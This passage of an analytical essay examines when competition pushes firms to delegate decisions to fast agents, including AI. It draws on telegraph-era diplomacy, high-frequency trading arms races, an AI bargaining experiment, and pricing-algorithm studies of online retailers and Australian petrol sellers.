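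The battle of New Orleans, often cited as an example of the harm done by slow letters, shows a limit of delegation. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, British troops attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. The attack did not break the peace, since the treaty would end the war only when both governments had ratified it, but news of the treaty reached the United States only in February. Both commanders were already free to act at once, and more freedom would not have helped because the news they lacked was in Europe. A delegate on the spot may know more about local events but less about everything else that matters to the principal, and this ignorance is part of *d*.

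The telegraph then shortened the delay, while the envoys stayed at their posts. Steury (2004), in a review of the historian David Paull Nickles's book *Under the Wire*, writes that the telegraph cut communication times from weeks or months to less than a day. Foreign ministries took over decisions that ambassadors had made for themselves. The threshold predicts this, because a smaller *L* weakens the case for a delegate. Faster technology can therefore reduce delegation if it brings the principal closer to events.

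The change also had drawbacks. Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* that the faster pace of disputes made emotional decisions more likely. Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Vienna, deplored colleagues who had once acted for themselves and were "now content to be at the end of the wire", according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. Delegates who lose the habit of deciding will be harder to rely on when communication fails.

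The loss of discretion was far from complete. Steury suspects that the new limits on ambassadors were "more apparent and annoying than real", since governments still hesitated to ignore senior envoys. Nickles likewise concludes in *Under the Wire* (2003), according to Publishers Weekly's review, that telegraphy did not always take away envoys' autonomy. Expense also slowed some messages. The American secretary of state's first enciphered telegram by transatlantic cable, in 1866, cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. In July 1914 the American vice-consul general in Budapest, under orders to save money, sent his warnings of war by letter, and they reached Washington the day before Austria declared war on Serbia.

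### Between approval and autonomy

A principal can also let a delegate act while limiting its discretion. The Admiralty wrote orders beforehand and reviewed decisions afterwards, and a modern firm can do the same.

| Arrangement | Delay for an ordinary decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy fixed in advance | None | Situations that the policy's authors did not foresee |
| Limit on spending or actions | None within the limit | Many small errors that each stay within the limit |
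| Approval for rare cases only | None for most decisions | The delegate must recognise the rare cases |
| Review afterwards | None | Harm that nobody can undo |

A simple limit can greatly reduce *d*. The program that prices perfectly except for listing the headphones at zero once in 500 decisions has a *d* of about 0.2. If the owner forbids any price below $80, the same fault produces a price of $80, and *d* falls to about 0.01. The limit does some harm when the competitor charges less than $80, but if prices follow a bell curve, this happens about 2 per cent of the time and adds less than 0.01 to *d*. With the limit, the program easily beats the manager who takes two hours.

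Having the manager decide only the rare hard cases can be better than handing over every decision or waiting for approval on all of them. Suppose a program's *d* is 0.05 in nine cases out of ten and 1.55 in the tenth, which averages 0.2. The manager's late decisions have an error of 0.16. If the program handles the easy cases and refers the hard ones to the manager, the average error falls to about 0.06. But if it cannot identify the hard cases and refers one in ten at random, the average stays close to 0.2. A firm considering this arrangement should therefore test whether the program can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, as well as how often it is wrong.

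In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) think fixed checks suit stable environments, while uncertain ones need people to step in case by case. They also recommend stricter control over irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the firm. Drafting the email is reversible, so an agent can do it freely and wait for approval only before sending. Waiting does little harm if the email can go out an hour later, but it doesn't work for a trade that must happen immediately.

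Even where speed doesn't matter, setting limits tends to replace approving each decision as the number of decisions grows. McCluskey's *Agenty AGI* describes an imaginary pizza company whose founder tells the cooks to follow a recipe exactly. The founder can control policy until the company has a few hundred people, but by then doing so takes most of the founder's attention. With thousands of employees, the founder would have to let them balance taste against health, and would cap their spending on long-term plans at a few per cent. Competition could therefore encourage delegation by rewarding size, even if every rival were slow.

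### Settling the strategy before trading starts

McCluskey's main proposal for high-frequency trading is a policy fixed in advance. *Agenty AGI* accepts that the best software might, in some sense, be an AI told to maximise long-term returns, but McCluskey expected safer designs to bring the same benefits in most cases. Developers could complete all the learning and make all the strategic decisions before the software started trading, while people still had time to help. They could also build the software to respond only to patterns in numbers, regardless of what the numbers represent, or give it no goal beyond the next number it produces. The program would not improve itself as it traded. A separate process would produce the next version, and McCluskey saw little pressure to let AI make the most far-reaching decisions in that process.

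This works best when events move quickly but follow patterns that change slowly, because the people who set the policy then only need to keep up with the patterns. Suppose the formula for out-of-date information also describes how patterns drift, and people revise the policy every week. If patterns last about a year, the error just before a revision is about 4 per cent of the variance due to changing patterns. If they last a month, it is about 37 per cent, and a rival whose software learns during the trading day would have a real advantage. Rivals can also study a fixed rule and exploit it, much as the pilot in Isaacs's game could if the ship repeated its turns.

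The proposal is weakest in situations nobody foresaw. Its success there depends on whether the program can recognise that something is unfamiliar and stop safely. A trading program that stops placing orders mostly gives up profit, although it may be left holding shares that are losing value, whereas a missile defence system that stops has failed at its job. The trading example is therefore rather favourable to McCluskey's case.

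McCluskey also had a reason to keep people involved in choosing the strategy. Gwern had written that traders want a "money pump", not advice. McCluskey doubted that a roughly human-level AI could tell a money pump that would fail gracefully from one that would collapse like Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998. Since people can choose the strategy before trading starts, their involvement need not slow any trade.

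But McCluskey conceded that the arrangement might not last. In chess, the human partner had become mostly a liability after about a decade, which McCluskey took as evidence that human-directed AI services are a stopgap. People whose job was to keep each decision in line with human aims would also make mistakes, creating pressure to replace them with an AI that seemed to share those aims.

The threshold formula misses this problem because it treats lateness as the principal's only fault. If the principal's own mistakes add a share *h* of the variance, the delegate does better once

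L > −ln(1 − d + h)/(2k)

With *d* at 0.2, *h* at 0.1 and deviations that last a day, the threshold falls from 2.7 hours to about 1.3. When *h* exceeds *d*, the delegate does better even with no delay. Chess reached that point, but both partners in a chess team want to win and the rules define winning exactly. In most businesses the principal knows better than the delegate what counts as success, so *d* should take longer to fall below *h*.

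### Advisers, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent* (2026), by Zhu, Thain and colleagues, compared AI advice with AI delegation when people were free to use or refuse either. In the experiment, 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three. Each player attached different private values to the colours. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade. Each game lasted nine turns.

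Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each turn, players chose privately whether to use the help. The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained. They compared the results with those of 72 earlier groups, which had no AI and averaged 53.7 per cent.

| Help available | What the AI did | Players who preferred it | Change in group gains, in percentage points |
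|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move that the player could change | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | Commented on a move that the player had drafted | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | Made the move without review | 19% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21 per cent preferred no help. The abstract calls the improvement with the delegate significant, but it does not meet the usual standard once the researchers correct for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

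Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", in which people weakened good proposals before submitting them. When players asked the adviser for an offer, they changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30 per cent of players changed their offers after hearing from the coach.

The trading results fit this explanation only partly. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help created almost as much value as the delegate's, 3.20 per trade against 3.29. The gap was larger for offers that players made without help, which created 3.11 per trade in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved everyone else's, but acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in those games. Groups with access to the delegate reached about 62 per cent of the possible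 gains, though they used it for only about half their offers. Simulated groups made up entirely of AI agents reached 59.5 per cent, when they should have done best if removing people were the whole explanation.

Delay may account for some of the difference. The model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond, and players had 60 seconds for each proposal. Players using the adviser or coach therefore had less time to read the response and prepare an offer, whereas the delegate made the move itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest pausing the clock while the model responds, which would separate the effect of lost time from that of human editing.

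Players who kept control did not clearly do worse. In delegate games, those who never used the AI to make an offer gained 21.8 per cent of the group's maximum on average, compared with 20.1 per cent for those who did and 17.9 per cent for players in the earlier groups without AI. Players who never used it may again have been better bargainers, which could explain part of the difference, but the result does not support premise 3, that rivals will exploit whoever keeps the delay. Trades in this game can benefit both sides, and a player who took longer over an offer did not lose it to someone faster.

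Zhu and colleagues propose a "veto window" as a compromise, in which the AI's decision takes effect after a set time unless the user stops it. The delay then never exceeds the window, even if the manager is in a meeting. For the headphone shop, with deviations that last a day, a 15-minute window would add an error of about 2 per cent of s². The window protects the owner only if someone is watching, and people who feel they must check every decision save little effort.

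## Why one side's speed leads others to follow

The comparison between waiting and delegating has so far left out what rivals do. Premise 3 is that rivals will exploit whoever keeps the delay. If so, a shop that would gladly wait for its manager's approval in a market without rivals may have to stop waiting once another shop is faster.

### A race for a fixed prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth *V*, such as the business of customers who buy from whichever shop first matches a price cut. Each firm can stay slow or pay *c* to be fast, where *c* includes the cost of equipment and the expected harm from a delegate's mistakes. If only one firm is fast, it takes the whole prize. Otherwise they share it equally. The table shows what a firm earns when *V* is 10 and *c* is 3.

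| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Stay slow | V/2 = 5 | 0 |
| Be fast | V − c = 7 | V/2 − c = 2 |

Whichever speed its rival chooses, a firm earns 2 more by being fast. In general the difference is V/2 − c, so speed is the better choice whenever it costs less than half the prize. Both firms therefore buy it, and each earns 2 instead of the 5 it would have earned if both had stayed slow. Together they spend 6 of the 10 on speed that gives neither an advantage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen differently. The firms could promise each other to stay slow, but either could then earn 7 by breaking the promise. If speed cost 6, a lone fast firm would earn 4, less than the 5 it would earn by staying slow, so neither would buy it.

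In this race, premise 4 depends on whether *c* is less than V/2. A firm counts only the harm it bears itself, so if a delegate's mistakes mostly hurt customers or the public, *c* is small and the race starts more easily.

Speed is worth an extra 2 to each firm whether or not its rival has it, though, so each would choose it even if it knew the other never would. This means neither firm is following the other. One firm's speed can lead another to follow only if speed becomes more valuable to a firm when its rivals have it.

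Speed is also profitable for only a few firms. If *m* firms are already fast and share the prize, another gains by joining them only if V/(m + 1) is more than *c*. With the same numbers, three fast firms each earn about 0.33 after paying for speed. A fourth would cut each share to 2.5, which is less than speed costs, so every other firm does better by staying slow and giving up this prize. So even if fast firms always beat slow ones, it does not follow that every firm must delegate. Whether the slow firms survive depends on what they earn elsewhere.

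### When rivals' speed makes speed more valuable

When a rival does more of something, doing more of it oneself becomes more worthwhile if the choices are strategic complements, and less worthwhile if they are strategic substitutes. In traditional models of financial markets, such as Grossman and Stiglitz's from 1980, acquiring information is a strategic substitute. As more traders learn a piece of news, the price reflects it more fully, and the news becomes less valuable to anyone else.

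Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2011), in *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, worked out when trading speed is a complement instead. In their model, news will soon show that a share is worth more or less than expected, with equal probability. Institutions such as banks and funds also have their own reasons to buy or sell the share, such as taxes or regulations. Slow institutions trade without knowing the news and sometimes can't find anyone to trade with. An institution can avoid both problems by paying for speed.

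Fast institutions harm slow ones by worsening the prices dealers offer. Dealers cannot tell whether a buyer is fast or slow, so they charge what the share is worth on average when someone wants to buy it. Fast institutions tend to buy when good news is coming, so the more of them there are, the more likely a buy order is to mean good news, and the more dealers charge every buyer. A slow institution that has no news and is buying for tax reasons pays the higher price too. Sellers receive less for the same reason. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

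In the paper's main numerical example, the news moves the share's value by 1, private reasons are worth 0.9, and a slow institution finds a trading partner 90 per cent of the time. With these values, the paper's formulas give the average gains below. The top row shows what the first institution to become fast would gain, and the bottom row shows what the last to stay slow would gain.

| Share of institutions that are fast | Gain if slow | Gain if fast, before paying for speed | Advantage of speed |
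|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 12% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| All | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Every institution's gains fall as more institutions become fast. Even if speed were free, each would gain 0.81 when all were slow and 0.45 when all were fast. But when all were slow, any one of them could raise its gain to 1 by becoming fast first. Biais and colleagues call this "akin to the Prisoner's dilemma".

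As the share of fast institutions rises from about 17 per cent to about 94 per cent, slow institutions lose more than fast ones, so the advantage of speed grows. Prices in this range are bad enough that a fast institution trades only when its news and its private reasons agree, which is half the time. A slow institution has no news, so it trades whenever it finds a partner, which is nine times in ten, and therefore pays the worse price more often. If slow institutions found partners less than half the time, the worse price would hurt fast ones more, and speed would be a substitute, meaning its advantage would shrink as more institutions became fast. Speed is also a substitute when very few institutions have it, because a fast institution then trades at every opportunity.

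In this model, firms buy speed in response to faster rivals only if enough rivals are already fast and slow firms were trading fairly well before that. If slow firms rarely managed to trade anyway, they have less reason to copy a faster rival.

### Two stable outcomes

When speed is a complement, the same market can settle at very different speeds. In the example, speed has a fixed cost of 2, which the largest institutions can spread over ten markets and the smallest over about eight. If nobody is fast, speed is worth 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 to the largest institutions, slightly less than it costs, so nobody buys it. If everybody is fast, speed is worth about 3.7 even to the smallest institutions, so nobody gives it up. Both outcomes are equilibria, because no institution gains by changing its choice alone.

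In a third equilibrium, 28.5 per cent of institutions are fast, but Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2012), in slides also called *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, describe equilibria of this kind as unstable. This share is a tipping point. If institutions expect slightly more than 28.5 per cent to be fast, speed becomes worthwhile for some that would otherwise have stayed slow, and their choice makes it worthwhile for others, until all are fast. If speed costs 2.5, the tipping point rises to 48.3 per cent. In a later version of the work, Biais and colleagues describe "investment waves", in which institutions invest "just to keep up with the others".

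This supports the idea that firms copy each other's speed, but it weakens the "must" in the argument's conclusion. With the same technology, costs and competition, the market can stay slow if everyone expects it to. Competition keeps the market fast once it is fast, but in this example it does not force a slow market to speed up.

The institutions would also be much better off if they all stayed slow. An institution that trades in ten markets gains 8.1 when all are slow and 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 when all are fast. Institutions overinvest in speed because each considers its own gain but not the worse prices it causes for everyone else.

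Some speed can still be worth having, because fast institutions find trading partners more reliably. In another of the paper's examples, slow institutions find a partner only 30 per cent of the time and speed costs 1.6. Every institution then buys speed, although total gains would be highest if only 56 per cent did. In the published version, *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) also concluded that institutions invest too much in speed, and found that a tax on it would do more good than a ban.

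Evidence from real markets supports the claim that fast traders worsen prices for others. *Is Trading Fast Dangerous?* (Foucault and Moinas, 2018), a review of the research, describes a study by Shkilko and Sokolov of the microwave links that carry prices between Chicago and New York. They found that when rain slowed these links, adverse selection fell in New York trading of funds that track share indexes. But it also matters who is fast. Firms that quote prices on the Nordic exchanges of Nasdaq OMX got better at avoiding adverse selection after they paid for faster connections.

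The benefits of speed are harder to measure, and Foucault and Moinas knew of no direct estimate of what traders gain by finding partners sooner. They also describe a model by Pagnotta and Philippon in which exchanges offer too little speed, because an exchange that stays slow avoids competing directly with a fast one. These studies also do not show that real firms copied one another. Biais and colleagues suggested testing whether trading desks adopt fast systems at an accelerating rate as more desks have them, but they did not carry out the test.

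### A prize that does not shrink

Normally, when more firms compete for a profit, it shrinks until it is no longer worth pursuing. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found an exception in the gaps that briefly open between the prices of closely related investments. Competition made these gaps close faster but did not make them rarer or smaller.

One such gap opens between a contract on the S&P 500 index traded in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When the Chicago price jumps, the New York quotes are briefly out of date, and whoever reaches them first can profit by trading at the old price. This is called latency arbitrage. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one gap was worth about $75 million a year.

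The gaps persist because exchanges usually process orders one at a time. Even if every trader learned the news at the same instant and used identical equipment, one order would come first and take the profit. Speed bumps and auctions that process orders in batches are attempts to change this. In the two-firm race, *V* stays the same while the speed needed to win it keeps rising, so a firm that bought enough speed last year may have to buy more this year to keep its share.

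### Counting the losers

Nobody knew how much money these races involved across a whole market, because ordinary exchange records show only orders that succeeded. If five traders try to buy at an out-of-date price and one gets there first, the record shows only that one purchase, with nothing to indicate that there was a race.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this with the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange send each other, including the exchange's replies to traders who arrived too late to take a quote or to cancel one of their own. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest companies on 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015.

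Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The first two participants' messages also had to arrive too close together for the later sender to have been reacting to the earlier one. The allowed gap was never more than half a millisecond.

By this definition, the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, they would have come close enough together to look like a race at most about four times a day. The next 250 companies averaged 70 races a day.

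The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and the median was 46 millionths. In about 4 per cent of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small variations in the exchange's computers put the other ahead. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, at least 20,000 times the most common margin.

For an average large company, a day's races lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about 22 per cent of the value traded. Races were worth about £2 on average, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of them when measured one second later.

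Between them, six firms won 82 per cent of the races and lost about 85 per cent, as one would expect from the simple race when all the serious competitors have paid for speed. Four of the six mostly traded against other people's outdated quotes, taking about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided. The other two did a good deal of both taking and providing.

The profits from races came to about 0.42 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) of the value of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races. Aquilina and colleagues call this a tax because those who quote prices expect to lose money to faster traders and charge everyone a little more to cover it. They estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading immediately at quoted prices by 17 per cent.

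Winning these races in British stock trading was worth about £60 million a year. Applying the same relationship to other stock markets gave about $5 billion a year worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how long a race could last. The estimate for 2020, when trading was unusually heavy, was $7 billion. The British figures come from races observed directly, but only on one exchange over nine weeks. The worldwide figures also assume that races make up a similar share of trading elsewhere, and they leave out bonds, currencies and other markets where similar races occur.

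### Who has to be fast

Only the fastest traders can pick off out-of-date quotes, so a firm that makes its living this way needs speed. Most investors lose little by being slower. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence extra because other traders are faster, and a pension fund that trades £1 billion in a year pays about £50,000. Speed costs far more than that. In their 2012 slides, Biais and colleagues mention a new cable between New York and London that cost $300 million and cut the round trip by 5.2 thousandths of a second. A fund that stays slow has made a sensible choice, and Aquilina and colleagues think that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about the extra charge.

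Firms that quote prices fall in between. Speed helps them cancel a quote before someone else takes it. But firms outside the leading six had posted the quotes behind 58 per cent of the trading in races, so many slower firms were still quoting prices. In Aquilina and colleagues' model, a slow firm can keep quoting prices even though it loses every race, because it earns enough from the usual gap between its buying and selling prices to break even.

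In trading, then, premise 3 is true but the conclusion is false. Fast firms exploit slow ones hundreds of times a day in each large company's shares, and the slow firms mostly stay in business because each loss is small and they can pass it on. In Biais and colleagues' model, slow institutions can leave the market, but in the example above they do so only once about 94 per cent of institutions are fast. The London figures cover only races over public news and leave out other advantages of being well informed, so we cannot tell from them how close real markets are to that point.

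The headphone shop may be in a worse position than the pension fund, because it cannot pass its losses on if customers can buy the same headphones elsewhere for less. Whether it can stay slow depends on how much of its profit comes from customers who compare prices by the minute. The shop can give those customers up if they bring in 5 per cent of its profit, but probably not if they bring in 80 per cent.

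### Delegating without checking

People who use AI at work face a similar choice when they decide whether to check its output. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma between responsible users, who check the output when the task requires it, and delegative users, who accept it with little scrutiny so they can produce more. A user does best by delegating while others check, next best if everyone checks, worse if everyone delegates, and worst by checking while others delegate. The earnings in the two-firm race, 7, 5, 2 and 0, follow the same order.

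If everyone delegates, undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the work. Hila argues that a population can still become locked into delegating. People differ in how many others must delegate before they will too, so a few early adopters can lead the next group to delegate, and so on until a critical mass has joined. After that, anyone who still checks is at a disadvantage because the majority produce more. Stopping is also hard, since people have learned the tools and arranged their shared work around them. Seeing others benefit from delegating is enough to draw people in, even if they never discuss it.

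Hila adapts a formula from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how inferior technologies can keep their hold on a market. The benefit of a practice to each user is

P(n)/C + rn

where *n* is the number of users, *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* measures the gain from doing the same as others. Arthur emphasised the advantage of numbers. Hila adds that beyond some level of adoption, *P* falls as *n* rises.

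An invented example shows what each part does. Let *n* be the share of people who follow a practice, and let *r* be 2 for both practices. Checked work has a quality of 10 and takes two hours. Unchecked work takes one hour and has a quality of 8 when hardly anyone delegates, but 4 when everyone does.

| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 10/2 + 2 = 7 | 10/2 + 0 = 5 |
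| Delegate | 8/1 + 0 = 8 | 4/1 + 2 = 6 |

Delegating scores 1 more than checking in both columns, so everyone delegates and ends up with 6 when they could have had 7. The quality of the work has also fallen from 10 to 4. In this example, people keep delegating despite the lower quality because they gain from doing the same as others. Without that gain, the right-hand column would read 5 for checking and 4 for delegating, and some people would go back to checking.

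Hila does not think lock-in is inevitable or that it must last. Lock-in can break down if nobody can tell good work from bad and errors multiply. A lasting minority might keep checking because they value understanding or reliability more than output. People who talk openly about how to use AI may come to feel bound by what they agree on, which works best in small groups. Organisations can also require records of where work came from and punish people who skip checks.

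The model is purely theoretical, and Hila assumes the order of the four outcomes without measuring it. The weakest assumption is that a lone checker does worst. This is plausible if buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, since the checker then spends more time for the same price. But if an accountant can prove that a person reviewed the accounts, clients may pay extra, especially once most other accounts have become unreliable. Checking could then become more profitable as others abandon it, which would make delegation a strategic substitute.

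Penalties can also change the choice, but their effect depends on who imposes them. In the example, a fine of more than 1 for unchecked work makes checking the better choice whatever others do. An employer can impose that fine on its own staff, but if rival firms do not do the same, it may become the only firm in its market that checks. A regulator or professional body can fine every firm, if it can find out which work was not checked.

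## Delegates as commitments, and when the slower side gains

So far, the case for delegating has rested on saving time or using what the delegate knows. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a delegate can also bind its principal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $300,000 for a house and its owner would accept $260,000. If they bargain in person, the owner knows that the buyer can offer more. If the buyer instead sends an agent with authority to pay no more than $270,000, and then cannot be reached, the owner must take $270,000 or lose the sale. The agent helps the buyer because it cannot raise the offer, even if it is no faster or better informed than the buyer.

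This is a commitment, a way of binding oneself to a future response so that others adjust to it. Schelling saw two ways to make a commitment through a delegate. The principal can give the delegate instructions that are hard to change, as the house buyer does, or choose a delegate with different interests. A motorist who threatens to sue over a minor accident may well be bluffing. An insurance company that makes the same threat is more believable because it has to protect its reputation in thousands of later claims.

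In the threshold formula, a delegate's different aims were only a harm, counted as part of *d*, but here they are the reason for hiring the delegate. Slow communication can help too. Before the telegraph, an envoy a month's sail from home could truthfully say that he had no power to concede more.

### Competing on output

John Vickers (1985) and, separately, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed that commitment can create competitive pressure to delegate even when nobody needs to decide quickly. In the simplest version, two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output *Q* rises. With suitable units, the price minus the cost of making one unit is 1 − Q, so a firm that makes *q* units earns q(1 − Q).

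Suppose first that the owners choose output themselves. If the rival produces *r*, a firm's best output is (1 − r)/2. When both firms produce 1/3, neither can earn more by changing only its own output, and each earns 1/9.

Now suppose one owner hires a manager and pays a bonus for sales as well as profit, so that the manager values each unit sold at an extra *b*. The manager's best output is (1 + b − r)/2, which is more than the owner would choose whatever the rival does. The rival knows about the bonus, expects the manager to produce more, and so produces less. The owner's best choice of *b* is 1/4, at which the manager produces 1/2 and the rival produces 1/4. The margin on each unit drops from 1/3 to 1/4, but the firm sells enough extra units that its profit rises to 1/8. The rival's profit falls to 1/16.

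The rival's owner can also hire a manager. If both owners set bonuses at the same time, each chooses 1/5, each manager produces 2/5, and each firm earns 2/25. The table shows one firm's profit in each case.

| | Rival's owner decides | Rival's manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Owner decides | 1/9 = 0.111 | 1/16 = 0.063 |
| Manager decides | 1/8 = 0.125 | 2/25 = 0.080 |

Each owner earns more by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and earn 0.080 each, when they would have earned 0.111 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the race for speed, but here the profits don't depend on how quickly the managers decide. Competition can therefore push firms to delegate even if premises 1 and 2, which concern delay, are false. Customers gain because the margin of price over cost falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

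### What the rival has to see

The bonus works only if the rival knows about it. Suppose the contract is secret and the rival makes 1/4, expecting the manager to make 1/2. The owner could then raise profit from 0.125 to 0.141 by telling the manager to make 3/8 instead. A rival who suspects this has no reason to hold back to 1/4. The only outputs that neither side would want to change are the original ones, 1/3 each, as if nobody had delegated. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments when the owner is free to make the manager want whatever the owner wants. The same problem applies to a public contract that the owner and manager can secretly rewrite.

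In 1995 Kyle Bagwell found that a commitment can lose its value if the rival observes it with even slight error. Suppose the rival receives a report on the contract that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the rival is already certain that the owner has offered the bonus, it will treat a report of no bonus as one of the rare errors and ignore it. The owner will then drop the bonus, because doing so won't change the rival's output, and the rival will be wrong. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the game has another equilibrium, in which the owner's choice is partly random and the rival therefore pays attention to the reports. When errors are rare, this equilibrium comes close to the result of full commitment.

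Firms usually keep their software secret and can change it in minutes, which makes it a poor commitment. But a firm can show others a program more completely than it can show them a manager's intentions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Firms could do the same if each could check that the program it read was the one running.

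### Competing on price

Shops usually set prices and let customers decide how much to buy, which reverses the logic of the output game. Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing. A shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 1 − p + r/2. Its most profitable price is 1/2 + r/4, which rises with its rival's price. If both shops are equally quick, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444.

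Now suppose one shop sets its price once a week while the other responds within minutes, before many customers have bought anything. If the slow shop charges *s*, the fast one will charge 1/2 + s/4. The slow shop knows this, so it expects to sell

1 − s + ½(1/2 + s/4) = 5/4 − 7s/8

Its profit is this amount times *s*, which is highest when *s* is 5/7, or about 0.714.

| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
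| Either shop, if they are equally fast | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Slow shop with a fast rival | 0.714 | 0.446 |
| Fast shop with a slow rival | 0.679 | 0.460 |

Both shops earn more than before, and the slow one would earn less if it caught up. The slow shop's price is a commitment because its rival can treat it as settled for the week. At a price of 0.667, a small increase barely reduces a shop's profit, because the extra money from each sale nearly makes up for the lost sales. The increase becomes worthwhile if the rival responds by raising its own price a quarter as much, since that sends some customers back. A price cut likewise attracts fewer customers when a fast rival responds by cutting its own price. If the slow shop bought the same software as its rival, its price would no longer be a commitment, and both prices would fall back to 0.667.

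In the output game, a firm gains by committing to compete aggressively, because its rival then cuts output, while in the price game it gains by committing to compete mildly, because its rival then does the same. This also applies to human delegates. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) mentions a 1988 result by Giacomo Bonanno and John Vickers showing that manufacturers can soften price competition by selling through independent retailers.

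Speed is a strategic substitute in this example. The first shop to acquire it gains 0.016 in profit, and the second to do so loses 0.002. Both shops would rather be the fast one, so they may race to acquire speed first, but once one has it, the other has no reason to acquire it too.

The slow shop's gain is only about half a per cent, but it is larger when customers switch more readily. In Brown and MacKay's own example, a shop that charges p while its rival charges r sells 1 − p + r, and each shop earns 1 if they are equally fast. If one is far faster, it earns 1.56 and the slow shop earns 1.125. If it can change its price only twice as often, it still earns 1.21 and the slow shop 1.08. Either of two equally fast shops would then give up as much as 8 per cent of its profit to become the slower one, although its rival would gain more from the change.

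The example leaves out the harm from out-of-date prices, because demand and costs never change. If the slow shop's price were typically about 7 per cent away from the best one, the losses would cancel its gain in the first example. To gain, the slow shop must also be unable to react quickly, or at least appear so. Once the fast shop has settled on 0.679, the slow one would earn more by cutting its own price to 0.670, so a rival has little reason to believe a promise not to do so from a shop with fast software. Old equipment is more convincing, as is a manager who is known to approve prices only on Mondays. In such a market, a human approval step can be worth keeping because it is slow.

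### Online shops that work at different speeds

Brown and MacKay tested these ideas on the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines in the United States (Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens). They recorded the prices of seven brands every hour from April 2018 to October 2019 and referred to the retailers only by letters. The last column below, from a model they fitted to the data, compares each retailer's profit with what it would earn if all five set prices simultaneously.

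| Retailer | When it changes prices | Price of identical products, compared with A | Estimated gain in profit from unequal speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – | 22% |
| B | At any hour, but less often than A | 7% higher | 6% |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 10% higher | 11% |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher | 5% |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher | 4% |

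The two fastest retailers did react to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A made 13 per cent more changes to its own price for it than it otherwise would have, and B made 34 per cent more. Brown and MacKay compared these weeks with weeks in which D could have changed the price but didn't, which helps to rule out coincidence. But the reactions took two or three days to appear, which is slow for retailers that can change a price within the hour. The theory depends on the fast shop responding before the slow one has sold much, and after three days D had already made nearly half its weekly sales.

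The slowest retailers charge the most, as the theory predicts, but in the fitted model the large price differences come mainly from differences in customers. E would charge 36 per cent more than A in the model even if all five retailers set prices at the same moment, and it charges 32 per cent more with the actual speeds. Unequal speeds raise everyone's prices in the model, by 5 per cent on average.

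The estimated profits fit the idea that slow firms can gain, since D and E both earn more than they would if no retailer had a speed advantage. But these gains come from the model, as Brown and MacKay did not observe profits. They estimated market shares from Google searches and assumed that all five retailers had the same costs. They also assumed that faster retailers respond in time, so the model can estimate how large the effect would be but cannot show that it exists.

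Brown and MacKay estimate that unequal speeds reduce consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay, by 4 per cent. If the same held for all the personal care products these retailers sell online, their customers would lose about $300 million a year. Most of that money would go to the retailers, while the loss to society as a whole would be small.

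### The petrol company that lost its data

Better evidence comes from a market where one firm became slower and its rivals did not. Australia's five main petrol retailers used to share the prices at all their stations through a company called Informed Sources, which updated them every 15 or 30 minutes. Drivers could not see the data. In 2014 the competition regulator took Informed Sources and the retailers to court, arguing that the service helped the retailers coordinate prices. Under the settlement, one retailer left the platform. The other four could still follow its prices because Informed Sources sent people to collect them, but the retailer that left could no longer follow theirs nearly as quickly.

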